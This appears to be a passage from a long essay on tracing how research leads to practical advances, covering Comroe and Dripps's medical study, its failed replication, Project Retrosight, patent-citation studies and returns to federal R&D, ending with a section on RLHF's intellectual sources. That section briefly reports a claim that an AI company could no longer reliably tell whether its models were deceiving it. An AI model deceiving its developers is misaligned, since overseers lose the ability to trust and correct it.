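Because Battelle repeated three of the TRACES cases, two teams traced the origins of ferrites, the recorder and the pill. Comparing their lists could show how far the results depended on who did the tracing. If the lists differed greatly, there would be little reason to trust the percentages, even if the overall conclusions agreed.

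In their 1974 article *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, Comroe and Dripps counted the pacemaker as the only biomedical advance in Battelle's study. Their main objection to such studies, including TRACES and Battelle's, was that the people who ran them had picked the examples themselves. Judging more carefully which events were decisive can't correct for that choice.

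## Tracing medical advances, and the attempt to repeat the method

Julius Comroe of the University of California, San Francisco, and Robert Dripps of the University of Pennsylvania asked doctors to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, then traced the research behind each one. *Science* published the results on 9 April 1976 as "Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science." Comroe and Dripps judged 529 articles essential to the advances, and 41 percent of these had no clinical aim when they were written. By a different measure, 62 percent of the research was basic.

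The study was a reply to Project Hindsight and to President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets." In 1974 Comroe and Dripps wrote that Johnson's view had led to a sharp rise in commissioned and contract research. They thought Hindsight had impressed Congress and the White House budget office because it was a study rather than another anecdote. They had plenty of anecdotes themselves, such as Wilhelm Roentgen discovering X-rays while working on a problem in physics, with no thought of helping a cardiologist see the coronary arteries. But they didn't think a national science policy should rest on such stories. A good deal of money was at stake. According to King and Ozonoff's *Biomedical Research, Politics and Health Policy* (1976), federal support for biomedical research had grown more than a thousandfold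 since 1945, to $1.7 billion.

### Choosing the advances and the articles

In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) reconstructed Comroe and Dripps's procedure from the 1976 article and a longer 1977 report. Forty physicians first listed the advances they considered important in their field. Comroe and Dripps combined the lists and sent them to another 40 to 50 specialists, who voted. Open heart surgery came first on almost every ballot. The rest of the top ten included blood vessel surgery, drugs for high blood pressure, intensive care and the prevention of polio.

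Comroe and Dripps then worked backwards from each advance, asking what people had to learn before the next step could follow. Open heart surgery needs a pump-oxygenator, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs during the operation. The surgeon John Gibbon began building one in 1934, the year pure heparin, which stops blood from clotting, became available. Jay McLean, a student assigned to study a substance that makes blood clot, had discovered heparin by accident. Comroe and Dripps listed 25 such "bodies of knowledge" for open heart surgery alone, from blood typing to wound healing.

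Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge in total that were essential to the ten advances. With help from 144 consultants, they examined about 4,000 articles, selected 2,500 for closer attention and chose 529 as key articles. An article qualified if it had changed the direction of research that later proved important to an advance, if it had supplied data, a concept, a method or a drug that the advance needed, or if it described the final clinical step.

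Because doctors voted on the advances, supporters of basic research couldn't choose the ones that suited them. Comroe and Dripps and their consultants still made the later choices, and the two men admitted to a "strong personal conviction" about how medical progress happens. As a partial check, they sent their tables of research reports for 42 of the bodies of knowledge to outside reviewers. The reviewers chose an average of 8.4 key articles per table, compared with 6.7 in the original selection. Comroe and Dripps didn't report how often the two selections included the same articles.

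### Two measures of basic research

Comroe and Dripps classified the key articles in two ways. An article was clinically oriented if its author mentioned, even briefly, an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease. Speculation at the end of the article didn't count. They called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect as well as describe it. Research could therefore be both basic and clinically oriented.

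The table gives both measures, based on counts that Grant and colleagues reproduced. The second measure is a share of 567 entries, because some articles fitted more than one type of research. Intensive care has no separate row.

| Advance | Key articles | Not clinically oriented | Basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery | 88 | 40% | 63% |
| Vascular surgery | 48 | 17% | 30% |
| Drugs for high blood pressure | 79 | 56% | 72% |
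| Treatment of coronary insufficiency | 65 | 32% | 60% |
| Cardiac resuscitation | 40 | 40% | 64% |
| Oral diuretics | 43 | 56% | 84% |
| Antibiotics | 54 | 24% | 56% |
| New diagnostic methods | 94 | 56% | 60% |
| Prevention of polio | 19 | 16% | 79% |
| All | 529 | 41% | 62% |

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for polio. Nearly four fifths of the research behind its prevention was basic, but only three of the 19 articles lacked a clinical aim. Most of the scientists were studying mechanisms because they wanted to deal with a disease, which Isenson would have called directed research. The 41 percent figure is therefore the right one to compare with Hindsight, rather than the 62 percent.

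Even the 41 percent isn't quite a measure of undirected research, because a scientist can have a practical aim outside medicine. During the Second World War, the physiologist John Lilly built a nitrogen meter to detect leaks in aviators' oxygen masks, and doctors later used it to test patients' lungs. A paper on the meter that never mentioned disease would count as not clinically oriented, although Lilly had a specific practical aim.

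The classification also depended on what appeared in print. Comroe and Dripps admitted in 1974 that they sometimes couldn't tell from a report why a scientist had begun the work. The scientist might have thought it unscientific to give a reason, or an editor might have cut it. Such omissions would make the share of work without a clinical aim look larger than it was. Authors who added a line about disease to please a funder would make it look smaller.

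### Discoveries that waited

Comroe and Dripps conceded that some of the delays they found in applying discoveries supported the demand for commissioned research. Between 1902 and 1910 Alexis Carrel developed almost every technique that vascular surgeons were using in the 1970s. He published in English, in journals that surgeons read, and won a Nobel Prize in 1912, yet his work was essentially lost until 1940. Physiologists had been reviving cats and dogs by pressing on the closed chest since 1878, but nobody applied the method to people until 1960.

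The delays are also relevant to Kostoff's argument that innovations arrive when the pool of knowledge is ready, regardless of who the entrepreneur is. Carrel's case is ambiguous, since surgeons in 1910 had his stitches but lacked heparin and antibiotics. Chest compression is harder for Kostoff to explain, because it needs little more than a pair of hands.

### How advocates used the figures

Supporters of basic research saw a use for the study before it had any results. In November 1974 the editor of *Circulation Research*, which published the preliminary article, urged readers to send copies to their representatives in government. The final report of 1977 was aimed at those who set budgets, and said that presidents, Congress and the budget office had been wrong to extend Hindsight's conclusions from weapons to medicine.

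The advice was sensible, but the comparison between the studies doesn't prove it. Comroe and Dripps had no rule excluding knowledge that an earlier treatment had already used, and they traced the electrocardiogram back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752. If they had traced a missile in the same way, they would probably have found a good deal of basic research behind it too.

Grant and colleagues wrote that funders and scientists often cited Comroe and Dripps's arguments, sometimes without naming the study, to support more money for basic biomedical research. In Britain the research councils' spending on basic research of all kinds rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, or from 42 to 61 percent of their civil R&D. Grant and colleagues avoided crediting Comroe and Dripps with the increase, and an article from 1976 seems unlikely to explain a rise in the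 1990s.

The study kept its reputation among doctors and scientists. Fye wrote in the introduction to a booklet on American contributions to cardiology that Comroe and Dripps had shown "so persuasively" that breakthroughs rest on earlier work by scores or hundreds of scientists. In 2010 a critic attacked the study in a panel discussion on animal research, and Speaking of Research defended it in a blog post, *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010).

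Some people who cited the figures got them wrong. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on how to judge the benefits of animal experiments, wrongly dates the study to 1970 and says that 2,500 publications contributed to just one of the ten therapies. Comroe and Dripps initially selected 2,500 articles for all ten therapies, before choosing the 529 they analyzed.

### Smith's criticisms

Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, examined the study in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). He called it "unscientific," according to Grant and colleagues, who based much of their own critique on his. Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained how they chose the forty physicians or the specialists who voted, or how they counted the votes. They also hadn't said how many people they approached, so readers couldn't tell whether the forty were everyone they asked or only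 those who replied.

He was more generous about their purpose. He thought the real lesson was that funders needed research on research to spend money more intelligently, and he regretted that nobody had followed the study with bigger and better ones. Comroe and Dripps had also used the phrase "research on research" to explain why they had put their laboratory work aside.

Grant and colleagues also could not tell why there were 42 tables for the reviewers, who the reviewers were, or whether Comroe and Dripps had each classified every article and then settled their differences. The 1977 report has 166 consultants and 663 key articles, where the earlier publication had 144 and 529. Grant and colleagues assumed that Comroe and Dripps had continued working, which seems likely, but the list of essential articles was not very firm if it could grow by a quarter in a year.

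### Repeating the method in neonatal intensive care

Grant and his colleagues at the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity that pays for a great deal of basic research, tried to repeat the study. They chose the intensive care of newborn babies, a field with a short and active history. Infant deaths in Britain had fallen from 59 per 1,000 live births in 1940 to 7 in 1990.

The researchers completed the first stage and improved on it by using a Delphi survey, in which the answers from one round shape the questionnaire for the next. In the last round they wrote to 1,758 doctors, nurses and other staff, and 45 percent replied. Mechanical ventilation ranked first, followed by replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps the air sacs in immature lungs from collapsing. Antenatal steroids, which doctors give to women likely to deliver early so that the baby's lungs mature faster, ranked third.

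An office error listed antenatal steroids twice on the final questionnaire, which may have helped them reach third place. The team studied the top three advances and then, after talking to its sponsors, added intravenous feeding and ultrasound, which had come sixth and tenth. This let a funder influence the choice of cases, which Comroe and Dripps had tried to prevent.

The second stage failed partly because the researchers couldn't define an essential body of knowledge in a way that gave useful results. When applied strictly, the definition produced much the same path for every advance, from a basic discovery through animal experiments and human trials to practice, but when applied loosely, it took in statistics, engineering and research methods with no obvious limit.

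Antenatal steroids show how difficult it is to decide which research was essential to a treatment. In 1969 a researcher named Liggins reported that hormones which brought on early labor in sheep also left the premature lambs with well-aerated lungs. Doctors published a trial in women in 1972, but the treatment became standard only in the 1990s, after researchers had used a statistical technique called meta-analysis to combine the results of many trials. On a loose reading, the mathematics of combining trials was as essential to the treatment as the sheep experiments.

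The second reason was that they couldn't find a systematic way to collect the articles. Each search led to further searches, and a different investigator would have ended up with different articles. They had no rule for deciding which papers were key. When they sent draft histories of the advances to 15 people in the field for comment, four replied.

The researchers who tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study concluded that they could do so only by changing it so much that a comparison with the original would mean little. They never reached the third stage, classifying the articles, so they didn't directly test the 41 or 62 percent figures. An easier test would have been to have several people independently classify the original key articles using Comroe and Dripps's definitions. That would at least have shown whether people applied the definitions consistently.

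### Counting citations instead

Grant and colleagues replaced the consultants with a citation index, a database that records which papers cite which others. For each of the five advances, they searched for papers from 1995 to 1999, collected every reference in those papers, and kept the most cited 5 percent as the next generation. They repeated this until they had four generations. The 321 recent papers on surfactant cited 5,402 different papers, of which 306 were cited often enough to be kept.

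To decide which papers were basic research, they used an existing classification of journals into four levels, from clinical observation (the *British Medical Journal*) to basic research (*Nature*), and gave every paper the level of its journal. They reported that basic research made up 2 to 21 percent of the oldest generation, though their table gives 23 percent for antenatal steroids. The last column below shows the share recalculated without the papers whose journals had no level.

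| Advance | Papers in the oldest generation | In basic journals | In journals with no level | Basic share of classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 181 | 18% | 36% | 28% |
| Replacement surfactant | 215 | 21% | 46% | 39% |
| Antenatal steroids | 876 | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Intravenous feeding | 51 | 4% | 55% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 201 | 2% | 39% | 3% |

These figures are far below 62 percent, but much of the difference may come from the method. The unclassified papers alone could raise the figures a lot. If all of those on surfactant were basic, the share of basic papers would be 67 percent.

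The look-back period was also short, a complaint scientists had made about Hindsight. The median paper in the oldest generation came out only 13 to 21 years before the median paper in the newest. For ventilation, surfactant and steroids, the share of papers in basic journals roughly doubled from the newest generation to the oldest, so tracing a fifth or sixth generation might well have raised it further.

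The citation study also defined basic research differently. It counted a paper explaining how surfactant works as clinical if it appeared in a clinical journal, whereas Comroe and Dripps would have counted the paper as basic wherever it appeared.

Because so many papers had no level, the team also looked at where the authors worked, assuming that universities do basic research and hospitals do clinical research. Between 35 and 49 percent of the oldest papers had a university address and no hospital address. The team acknowledged that this measure is crude, since plenty of university research is clinical. It gives a share of basic research about twice as large as the journal-based measure does for ventilation, surfactant and steroids, and many times as large for the other two advances. These differences suggest that neither measure should carry much weight.

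The authors warned against reading too much into their results, and reported that an expert who checked 280 recent papers on antenatal steroids found 56 of them, or 20 percent, irrelevant. They also said they had "indisputably" shown that the original study was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They had good evidence that nobody could repeat it from the published description. But a badly documented study can still be right, and their own method was too different to show whether the original result was wrong.

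### Following grants forward

Grant and colleagues suggested starting with early research and following it towards the clinic. Grant later helped to do this in Project Retrosight. *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research* (Wooding, Hanney and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project worked.

The team began with 1,347 grants for heart and stroke research that funders in Britain, Canada and Australia had awarded between 1989 and 1993. It briefly surveyed the researchers about what had come of their work. It then grouped the grants of those who answered by country, size, whether the research was basic or clinical, and whether its impact looked high or low, and drew a random sample. The final 29 cases were 15 basic projects and 14 clinical ones.

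For each case, investigators interviewed the lead researcher, read the papers and counted citations. Outside experts reviewed every write-up. A panel of nine then scored each project from 0 to 9 in five categories, where 9 meant the greatest benefit among the 29 projects and 0 meant none. The panel met for two days to discuss the largest disagreements and scored the projects again. The table gives the average scores.

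| Category | Basic research | Clinical research |
|---|---|---|
| Producing knowledge | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Helping future research | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Informing policy and products | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Improving health and health care | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Wider economic benefits | 1.1 | 1.2 |

All 14 clinical projects had some effect beyond the academic world, compared with nine of the 15 basic ones. Comroe and Dripps could not have found projects like the other six, because they looked only at research that doctors had ended up using. A project's score for producing knowledge also barely predicted its score for improving health, so funders can't safely use publications as a sign of benefit to patients.

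All five of the basic research projects with the greatest wider impact had a clear clinical motive, compared with three of the six with the least. This resembles Hindsight's finding about directed research, but the comparison covers only 11 projects. The team also drew up its list of possible factors partly by looking for what the high-impact cases had in common, so some association between those factors and success was likely from the start.

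Starting with grants reduces the problem of selecting on success but doesn't remove it. Of the 28 researchers first selected, 22 agreed to take part, and the team couldn't complete three of those cases, so it had to find replacements. Researchers whose projects had led to nothing may have been less willing to be interviewed. The team also chose a balance of projects that looked successful and projects that didn't, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary grant succeeds.

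The scoring scheme, called the Payback Framework, is weaker when investigators rely on researchers' accounts of their own influence. *Research impact*, a review of such methods, identifies this problem in a 2007 survey in Hong Kong, in which between a third and a half of lead researchers claimed to have influenced policy, practice or health services. Retrosight was less exposed to this problem because it used interviews with other people, documents and outside reviewers. Research funders in Canada, England and the United States later paid for a mental health version of Retrosight, announced in RAND's *What Makes Biomedical and Health Research More Likely to Benefit Patients* (2013).

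The scores also depend on when the panel meets. If a panel had scored Liggins's work on sheep in 1989, twenty years after he published it, the panel would have found a successful trial and a treatment that few doctors used routinely. It would probably have given the work a high mark for knowledge and a low one for health. Only a few years later, the treatment was becoming standard.

Following a grant forward also leaves the problem of dividing credit. One of the Retrosight cases was an evaluation of Heartstart Scotland, a program that put automatic defibrillators in all of Scotland's ambulances. More people survived cardiac arrest as a result of the program, and the evaluation helped persuade officials to continue it and ambulance services elsewhere to copy it. Wooding and colleagues gave most of the credit to the program and some to the research, but had no way to calculate the split.

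## Tracing research through patent and paper citations

Economists have also traced research without interviews, using the references in patents and scientific papers. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and the US patent office grants one only if the invention is new. Applicants must disclose any relevant prior art (earlier work) they know of, and the patent examiner can add more. Most references in patents are to earlier patents, but some are to scientific papers.

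Someone has to choose a counting rule, but a computer can then apply it to millions of citations, and anyone who applies the same rule to the same data will get the same count. Grant and colleagues, by contrast, could not reproduce Comroe and Dripps's choice of key articles.

### Public science in industrial patents

In an early study of this kind, the consulting firm CHI Research traced tens of thousands of references from American patents issued in 1987–88 and 1993–94 for the NSF, according to APS News' *Study Shows Importance of Publicly-Funded Science to Industry* (1997). Narin, Hamilton and Olivastro (1997), in *The Increasing Linkage Between US Technology and Public Science*, reported that 73 percent of the papers cited in US industry patents were public science, meaning that their authors worked at universities, government laboratories or other public institutions.

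This measures something different from the similar 70 percent figure in TRACES. Narin and his colleagues sorted papers by where the authors worked, not by why they did the research, so a university engineer's work on a sponsor's problem counted as public science. Companies also publish far fewer papers than universities, so even inventors citing papers at random would have cited mostly public science.

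The 73 percent is also a share of cited papers, and most patents cited none. In 1996 only 25 percent of the patents assigned to an organization cited a research article, according to the NSF's indicators for 1998. But between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, patent citations to science rose more than thirteenfold, while the world's output of scientific articles rose by about 13 percent. Engineers can hardly have changed how they work that much in about a decade, so some of the growth probably came from changes in how applicants and their lawyers wrote references.

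### Counting the steps between a paper and a patent

Many papers reach inventors only through other papers. To include these, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the citation distance between papers and patents in a 2017 article in *Science*. A paper cited in a patent has a distance of 1. A paper cited by a distance-1 paper but by no patent has a distance of 2, and so on.

Suppose that a scanner company files a patent in 2012 for a faster way of making magnetic resonance images. The patent is invented for this example, but the papers are real:

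1. The patent cites a 2007 paper by Michael Lustig, David Donoho and John Pauly, who showed that a scanner can make a good image from far fewer measurements than usual. Its distance is 1.
2. They cited a 2006 paper by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, who proved that one can recover certain signals exactly from a small random sample of their frequencies. Its distance is 2.
3. Candès and his coauthors cited a 1989 paper by Donoho and Philip Stark on recovering a signal when some of its frequencies are missing. Its distance is 3.

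A paper's distance is the length of the shortest citation chain between it and any patent. Other inventors' patents cite the 2006 paper directly, so its actual distance is 1 and the 1989 paper's is at most 2.

The same measure works for patents. A patent that cites a paper has a distance of 1, as Clancy explains in *How useful is science*. A patent that cites that patent but no paper has a distance of 2.

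Ahmadpoor and Jones applied this method to 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. About 80 percent of the articles that had been cited at least once were linked by citations to a later patent, and 61 percent of patents were linked back to an article. Linked papers and patents were typically two to four steps from the other domain. Computer science and nanotechnology were among the fields closest to patents. Mathematics was the farthest, probably because a theorem usually reaches an inventor through an applied paper, as in the scanner example. Counting only direct citations would make mathematics look much less useful than it is.

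Longer citation chains are weaker evidence, though. The average patent cites about three papers. If each paper cites 25 others with no overlap, a patent reaches 75 papers at the second step and 1,875 at the third. Part of the 80 percent figure therefore reflects how heavily scientists cite one another.

Many of the citations also don't reflect real influence. Arts and Melluso's *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* cites surveys in which inventors said roughly 50 to 70 percent of the papers cited in their patents had not been important to the invention. In another survey, academics said more than half of the papers they cited had influenced them only slightly. If half of the citations at each step reflect real influence, and the steps are independent, only one in eight three-step chains reflects influence at every step.

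The distance measure does seem to be related to the quality of inventions. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers and patents directly linked to each other had more impact within their own domains. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more novel and more often either very valuable or nearly worthless. But companies with better engineers may both read more science and invent better products, so neither result shows that the science made the inventions better.

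### Grants that led to no patent

Citations also let investigators follow grants forward, as Project Retrosight did for 29 grants. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat followed 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007.

A patent could be linked to a grant in two ways. It could acknowledge the grant directly, usually because the researchers' university had patented their work, or it could be a company's patent that cited a paper the grant had supported.

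| | Patent acknowledges the grant | Company's patent cites a paper from the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any life-science patent | 8.4% of grants | 31% of grants |
| Patent on an approved drug | Less than 1% | 5% |

Companies' use of published papers was almost four times as common as direct patenting, which policymakers often focus on. More than two thirds of the grants had no citing patent. Some were too recent to have one, and others may have been useful without leading to a patent.

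Li and colleagues also compared basic and applied grants, using several rough measures rather than trying to settle what basic research is. Most of the measures were based on words in the grant summaries. About 35 percent of the grants that mentioned a disease led to a paper cited in a company's patent, compared with 30 percent of those that didn't. Grants for research on patients and grants for other research had nearly identical rates. Even research on viruses and bacteria that was not about a disease was almost as likely to lead to a citing patent as research on complex animals.

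Isenson proposed his ratio of science to technology spending without success rates like these. The NIH rates suggest that, in medicine at least, basic projects succeed almost as often as applied ones. They give little support to those followers of Bush who claim that basic research is much more productive. But "success" here means one citation in one patent, which is far easier to achieve than contributing to a finished weapon. A grant whose summary mentions no disease may still have a medical purpose, so such grants are not the same as undirected research.

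### Patents that rely on federal research

Fleming, Greene and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole federal government in 2019, covering every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal support, or if it directly cited a patent or paper that did. By this rule, the share relying on federal research peaked at 30.0 percent in 2011 and was 28.2 percent in 2017. Among patents granted to foreign inventors in 2017, the share was 12.4 percent.

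Federal research contributed to 34.6 percent of patents from start-ups with venture capital, compared with 21.7 percent of all corporate patents between 1976 and 2016. Fleming and colleagues suggested that young companies can't afford as much research of their own. The Defense Department supported 6.2 percent of the inventions patented in 2017, more than any other agency, while the NSF supported 2.9 percent.

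These figures are weak evidence about undirected research, because federal support includes a great deal of applied work and development. The rule also counts patents too easily, since a single citation to a federally funded patent is enough. The count is too low in other ways. Companies keep some innovations as trade secrets, and the military classifies much of its work, so the method would miss part of what the Hindsight teams examined. Fleming and colleagues also ignored longer chains of citations.

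They acknowledged that they had no counterfactual, so they couldn't say how much of the research companies would have paid for themselves.

### Ideas that patents use without citing

An engineer who patents an antenna designed with Maxwell's equations has no legal reason to cite Maxwell, because the equations don't affect whether the antenna is new. Citation counts therefore miss most codified knowledge. Sherwin and Isenson thought undirected science reached technology mainly through such knowledge.

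Arts and Melluso tried to find this uncited knowledge by comparing the wording of patents and papers. Their study, which they describe as preliminary, covers 7.7 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and 75 million papers published since 1901. Their software extracted noun phrases, such as "monoclonal antibody," and found the earliest paper or patent to use each one. They then used a language model to filter out phrases unlikely to express a scientific idea. If a phrase had first appeared in a paper, they treated any later patent containing it as using that scientific idea.

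By this measure, 96 percent of patents used at least one scientific idea, but only 22 percent cited a paper. When the inventors applied for their patents, the ideas were 46 years old on average and the cited papers were 10 years old. Inventors very rarely cited the original paper for an idea more than 25 years old.

The 96 percent figure probably overstates the importance of science. The average patent contains 255 different phrases, so one match is easy to find. A term such as "polypropylene" can also become ordinary industrial vocabulary, and a packaging engineer who uses it in a patent may know nothing about the chemistry.

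The 46-year average is also less striking than it seems. An inventor who applied for a patent in 2000 could have used phrases from any of the previous 99 years, and phrases spread evenly over that time would have an average age of about 50. The average is better evidence that inventors use ideas from the whole century than that they prefer old ones. That still fits Sherwin and Isenson's explanation.

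Arts and Melluso found good evidence that inventors leave papers they know out of their patent citations. They looked at patents that used an idea from a paper that at least one inventor had already cited or helped to write.

| Evidence that an inventor knew the paper | Share of cases in which the patent cites it |
|---|---|
| An inventor had cited it in an earlier patent | 56% |
| An inventor had cited it in an earlier scientific paper | 26% |
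| An inventor had helped to write it | 36% |

Three Japanese researchers who discovered adiponectin, a hormone from fat tissue, didn't cite their own paper in their first patent on it. Patent citations serve mainly to establish what an inventor can legally claim, so an applicant has little reason to list everything that helped.

Arts and Melluso also tested whether the phrases reflected real use of science, using a 1994 survey in which managers of company laboratories reported how many of their projects had used research from universities or government laboratories. Laboratories that reported more use also had more scientific phrases in their patents. This held even for the 54 percent of laboratories whose patents cited no papers, though the result for that group was weaker when the researchers compared each laboratory only with others in its industry.

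Their data also give some idea of how knowledge travels with people. In the first five years after an idea appeared, about 12 percent of the patents that used it came from inventors who had worked with one of the paper's authors, shared a collaborator with one, or were authors themselves. Over the whole period the share was below 1 percent. This fits Hindsight's finding that personal contact was important, but the measure covers only people who had published or patented together. A student who learns a technique on an NIH grant and then joins a drug company may use it for thirty years without anyone citing the grant.

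The phrases also show ideas moving from patents to papers. Of the phrases that appeared in both, 43 percent appeared first in a patent. For instance, the biotechnology company Immunex introduced the term "interleukin-7," the name of an immune-system protein, in a patent it filed in 1988, and scientists later used the term in 997 papers. Tracing only citations from patents to papers would miss this movement.

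### What happens when funding changes

In 2025 Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked which drugs had links to research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40 percent of grants from 1980 to 2007. They then checked whether the patents on 557 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved between 2000 and 2023 cited papers from those grants.

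MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that about 59 percent of the drugs had a patent citing at least one paper from NIH-funded research, and 51 percent had a patent citing research from the bottom 40 percent of grants. The second figure is high partly because one citation is enough. If a drug's patents cite four NIH papers, and each has a 40 percent chance of coming from a low-scoring grant, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, close to the actual ratio of 51 to 59. When the researchers required at least a quarter of the citations to be to research at risk from the cut, 11.7 percent of the drugs qualified. They warned that a citation doesn't prove that a drug could never have existed without the research.

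A better way to estimate the effect of funding is to find cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. The NIH's rules create such cases. Committees of scientists score applications, and each of the NIH's institutes funds the highest-ranked ones until its money runs out. An application near the cutoff may get funding because its competitors that year were weak or because the institute had more to spend. As a result, some research areas receive more money than similar areas, largely by luck.

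Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million in public research funding led to a net increase of 2.3 company patents. Neither Hindsight nor TRACES could estimate the effect of additional funding. But the 2015 estimate relies on patents as a measure of benefit, and patents vary enormously in value.

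Patent counts can be a misleading way to judge a funding cut, because they can rise even when research gets worse. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina and colleagues, 2023) studied university researchers whose narrow fields had large, temporary cuts in federal funding. The researchers published less and were less likely to start high-tech companies, but they patented more. Private funders had replaced some of the lost money, and companies more often owned the resulting patents.

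Economists can avoid patents by looking at productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined major changes since the Second World War in the R&D money Congress gave to five federal agencies. They used the historical record to find changes that were not responses to the state of the economy or to new technology, then measured what happened to productivity afterwards.

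More money for nondefense R&D raised productivity, but only after eight to fifteen years. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that a 1 percent increase in the stock of nondefense R&D, meaning the accumulated value of past spending, raises business output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of the country's yearly output. In an economy producing $100 a year, adding 1 percent to the stock therefore costs 3.9 cents and brings in about 6 cents every year, a yearly return of roughly 150 percent. Their own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent.

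Those returns are extremely high, and other estimates are lower. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers put the average return on all R&D at 67 percent. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, points out that the two figures are compatible, because Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the return only on nondefense government R&D, while Jones and Summers included private R&D, which could have a much lower return.

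For defense R&D, Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of lasting productivity gains within fifteen years. Much of the extra defense money went to development, and the military keeps some of the results secret. The effects could also take longer than fifteen years to appear. Enrico Moretti and colleagues compared several countries in a 2025 study and found that defense R&D increased productivity, so the question is still open. These estimates don't measure whether defense research improves weapons, which is what Harold Brown wanted to know.

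The estimates for nondefense R&D also don't show how much of the gain came from basic research. Increases in nondefense funding favored basic research more than increases in defense funding did, but most of the extra money went to NASA, which also spent heavily on engineering. Fieldhouse and Mertens can say that the spending as a whole paid off, but not what would have happened if Congress had spent it all on undirected research.

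Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that in recent rounds of deficit reduction, Congress had mostly cut defense R&D and protected or increased nondefense R&D. They concluded that future cuts could damage productivity more if they fell mainly on nondefense research. Given the delay they measured, most of that damage would appear eight years or more after the cuts.

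## Crediting theory in AI safety: learning from human feedback

People who work on AI safety have a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and the NSF. Some study idealized rational agents, which are mathematical descriptions of a decision-maker that has fixed goals and always takes the action it expects to serve them best. They call this work agent foundations and hope it will help people control very capable AI systems. Others train and test the systems that companies are building now, and many think their methods owe little to this theory.

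Retrospective tracing can help with the part of the dispute about how much credit theory deserves for a method already in use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case. Companies use it to make language models follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Several of its developers worried about the dangers of AI, and they described the method in terms of preferences and rewards, which also appear in theories of rational choice.

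### How the method works

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Without further training, it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
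3. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

The scores rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B has the score $r_B$, the probability that a person will prefer A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73 percent. Engineers adjust the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

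$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

In the example, $L$ is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print this formula with the two scores swapped, apparently by mistake, since that version would raise the scores of rejected answers. They also report that reward models agree with people's choices only about 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

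All three leading AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes that OpenAI used RLHF in InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and that DeepMind's experience with a chatbot called Sparrow helped it build Gemini. Anthropic used RLHF for the assistant that became Claude, then began replacing the human judges with AI systems. By August 2026, in Ngo's view, Anthropic relied so heavily on AI assistance that it could not reliably tell whether its models were deceiving it.

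### The sources of the method

Lambert and colleagues begin their history with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, which taught that a good decision depends on both how likely an outcome is and how good it is. Their timeline closely resembles a TRACES chart, but it uses one kind of line for the continuous development of a technique and another for ideas that only inspired later work. Neither Lambert and colleagues nor Ngo mentions Project Hindsight or TRACES.

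The table takes most of its steps from their history and adds the 2011 work and the transformer. The finished technology is InstructGPT, from 2022, and its predecessor is GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI trained without human feedback. Hindsight's look-back periods, about twenty years for technology and thirty for science, put the cutoffs at 2002 and 1992. The sorting is only an illustration, since nobody from either study classified these steps.

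| Year | Step | Hindsight's rules | TRACES' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | An essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, published after his death, explains how to measure people's beliefs and desires from the bets they would accept. | Too old | Non-mission |
| 1947 | John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in Princeton, prove the central theorem of expected-utility theory. | Too old | Non-mission |
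| 1952 | Bradley and Terry, in Virginia, publish their method for ranking things by comparing two at a time, which suits taste tests. | Too old | Disputed |
| 1957 | Richard Bellman, at the RAND Corporation, publishes a general method for planning a sequence of decisions. | Too old | Disputed |
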